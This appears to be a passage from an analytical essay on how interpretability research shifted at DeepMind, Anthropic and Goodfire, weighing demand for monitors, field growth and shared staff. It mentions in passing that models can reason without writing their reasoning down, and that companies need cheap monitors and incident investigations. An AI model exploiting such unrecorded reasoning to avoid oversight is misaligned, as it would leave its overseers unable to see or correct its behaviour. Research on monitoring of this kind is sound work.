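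The timing fits only partly. Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted over the past year, so events in the summer of 2026 can't have started the shift. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the models Lindsey mentions, came out only in November. By then the team had useful tools as well as a need for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and had used independent methods to check the findings. The tools and the demand probably reinforced each other.

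Responding to demand can also be a form of learning. A company that discovers its models reason without writing down their reasoning has learned something about which tools it needs. But it would need monitors and incident investigations even if reverse-engineering were going well. Anthropic's change of direction is therefore weaker evidence against the ambitious programme than it first appears, although Lindsey also says a complete account has proved difficult.

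Nanda had described similar needs in July 2025. He thought interpretability could help companies test models, monitor them in use and analyse incidents. He stressed that monitors had to be cheap, because one could otherwise double Google's bill for running Gemini. The need to keep costs down favours probes but has little to do with understanding, and academic researchers may not face it.

However, companies are sometimes interested in ambitious research too. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been talking to Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Demand for oversight gives a company a reason to pay for ambitious research if it believes that researchers can understand models in detail.

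### Were money and jobs scarce?

Abbott's scarcity condition requires little growth in jobs and funding, but interpretability grew quickly. In the July 2025 interview, Wiblin estimated that mechanistic interpretability had gone from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. If a handful means 5 and hundreds means 200, the number grew each year by a factor of

(200 / 5)^(1/5) ≈ 2.1

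so the field roughly doubled every year. Even if it had grown only from 20 people to 100, the annual growth would have been 38 per cent.

Other evidence supports this. When Olah and colleagues at Anthropic advertised jobs in April 2024, they called the field small but growing quite quickly. Later that year, Saphra and Wiegreffe described it as growing dramatically, with a constant supply of new workshops, forums and guides. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people work on detecting concepts inside models. This figure overlaps with the review's estimate for pragmatic interpretability, since Nanda is listed under both.

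These rough estimates don't show whether the number of applicants grew faster than the number of jobs. If it did, researchers could have faced fierce competition even though the field was growing. But a field that expanded this much did not meet Abbott's condition.

The growth fits differentiation better. Researchers at Anthropic kept working on SAEs when DeepMind reduced its work on them. Goodfire was publishing ambitious work on neurons when DeepMind and then Anthropic moved away from complete reverse-engineering. Researchers who disagreed with one laboratory's choice could pursue their own programme elsewhere, so the pragmatists never had to take over everything the ambitious side had studied.

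Money helped spread the label "mechanistic", as Saphra and Wiegreffe argue. It is hard to tell whether funding also affected the decisions at DeepMind and Anthropic, because companies rarely publish a single research team's budget.

DeepMind's arguments are mostly about the scarcity of time and attention rather than money. Even a well-funded team has a limited number of experienced researchers, and more money won't delay the arrival of AGI. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that some researchers should pursue basic science out of curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. It also prefers topics that few people have explored, and considers it much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs.

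This resembles Abbott's account of young researchers who leave a worked-out approach to make a name for themselves, though the consequences differ. A team short of time has to choose what to work on, but it can leave the rest to people with different priorities instead of taking over a defeated rival's subjects.

### Was Anthropic's turn independent confirmation?

The two rival companies reached similar conclusions a year apart, but their researchers had close links, so the agreement may not be strong evidence that the conclusions were right. Nanda had worked for Olah at Anthropic. Kantamneni, who led the SAE study that Nanda co-wrote, was at Anthropic by May 2026 as a lead author on the work on natural language autoencoders. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote both DeepMind's negative results on SAEs and its pragmatic vision, also moved to Anthropic in 2026.

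The teams shared ideas as well as staff. Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic had written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Nanda, Conmy and others. Five Anthropic researchers, Lindsey among them, commented on drafts of DeepMind's pragmatic vision. The DeepMind team also lists Lindsey and Samuel Marks among those who made its points earlier and influenced its thinking.

Anthropic and DeepMind therefore influenced each other, rather than Anthropic simply following DeepMind. When DeepMind announced its pivot, Lindsey's group was already doing work that DeepMind called pragmatic, so the changes in direction were closer together than the announcements, which came a year apart.

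Statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If two equally reliable judgements have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as informative as the average of

2 / (1 + ρ)

independent judgements. With no correlation, two opinions count as two. If the correlation were 0.8, an invented figure, they would count as only about 1.1.

However, some of Anthropic's evidence was its own. Its researchers had seen how often circuit tracing fell short on a production model, and they had investigated incidents that happened after DeepMind's pivot. Their change of priorities is therefore more informative than if they had only read DeepMind's post and agreed with it.

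Shared training and friendships didn't guarantee agreement either. Like Nanda, Cammarata had worked closely with Olah and had lost confidence in detailed reverse-engineering. But by October 2026, Cammarata was arguing that it had a much better future than he had feared.
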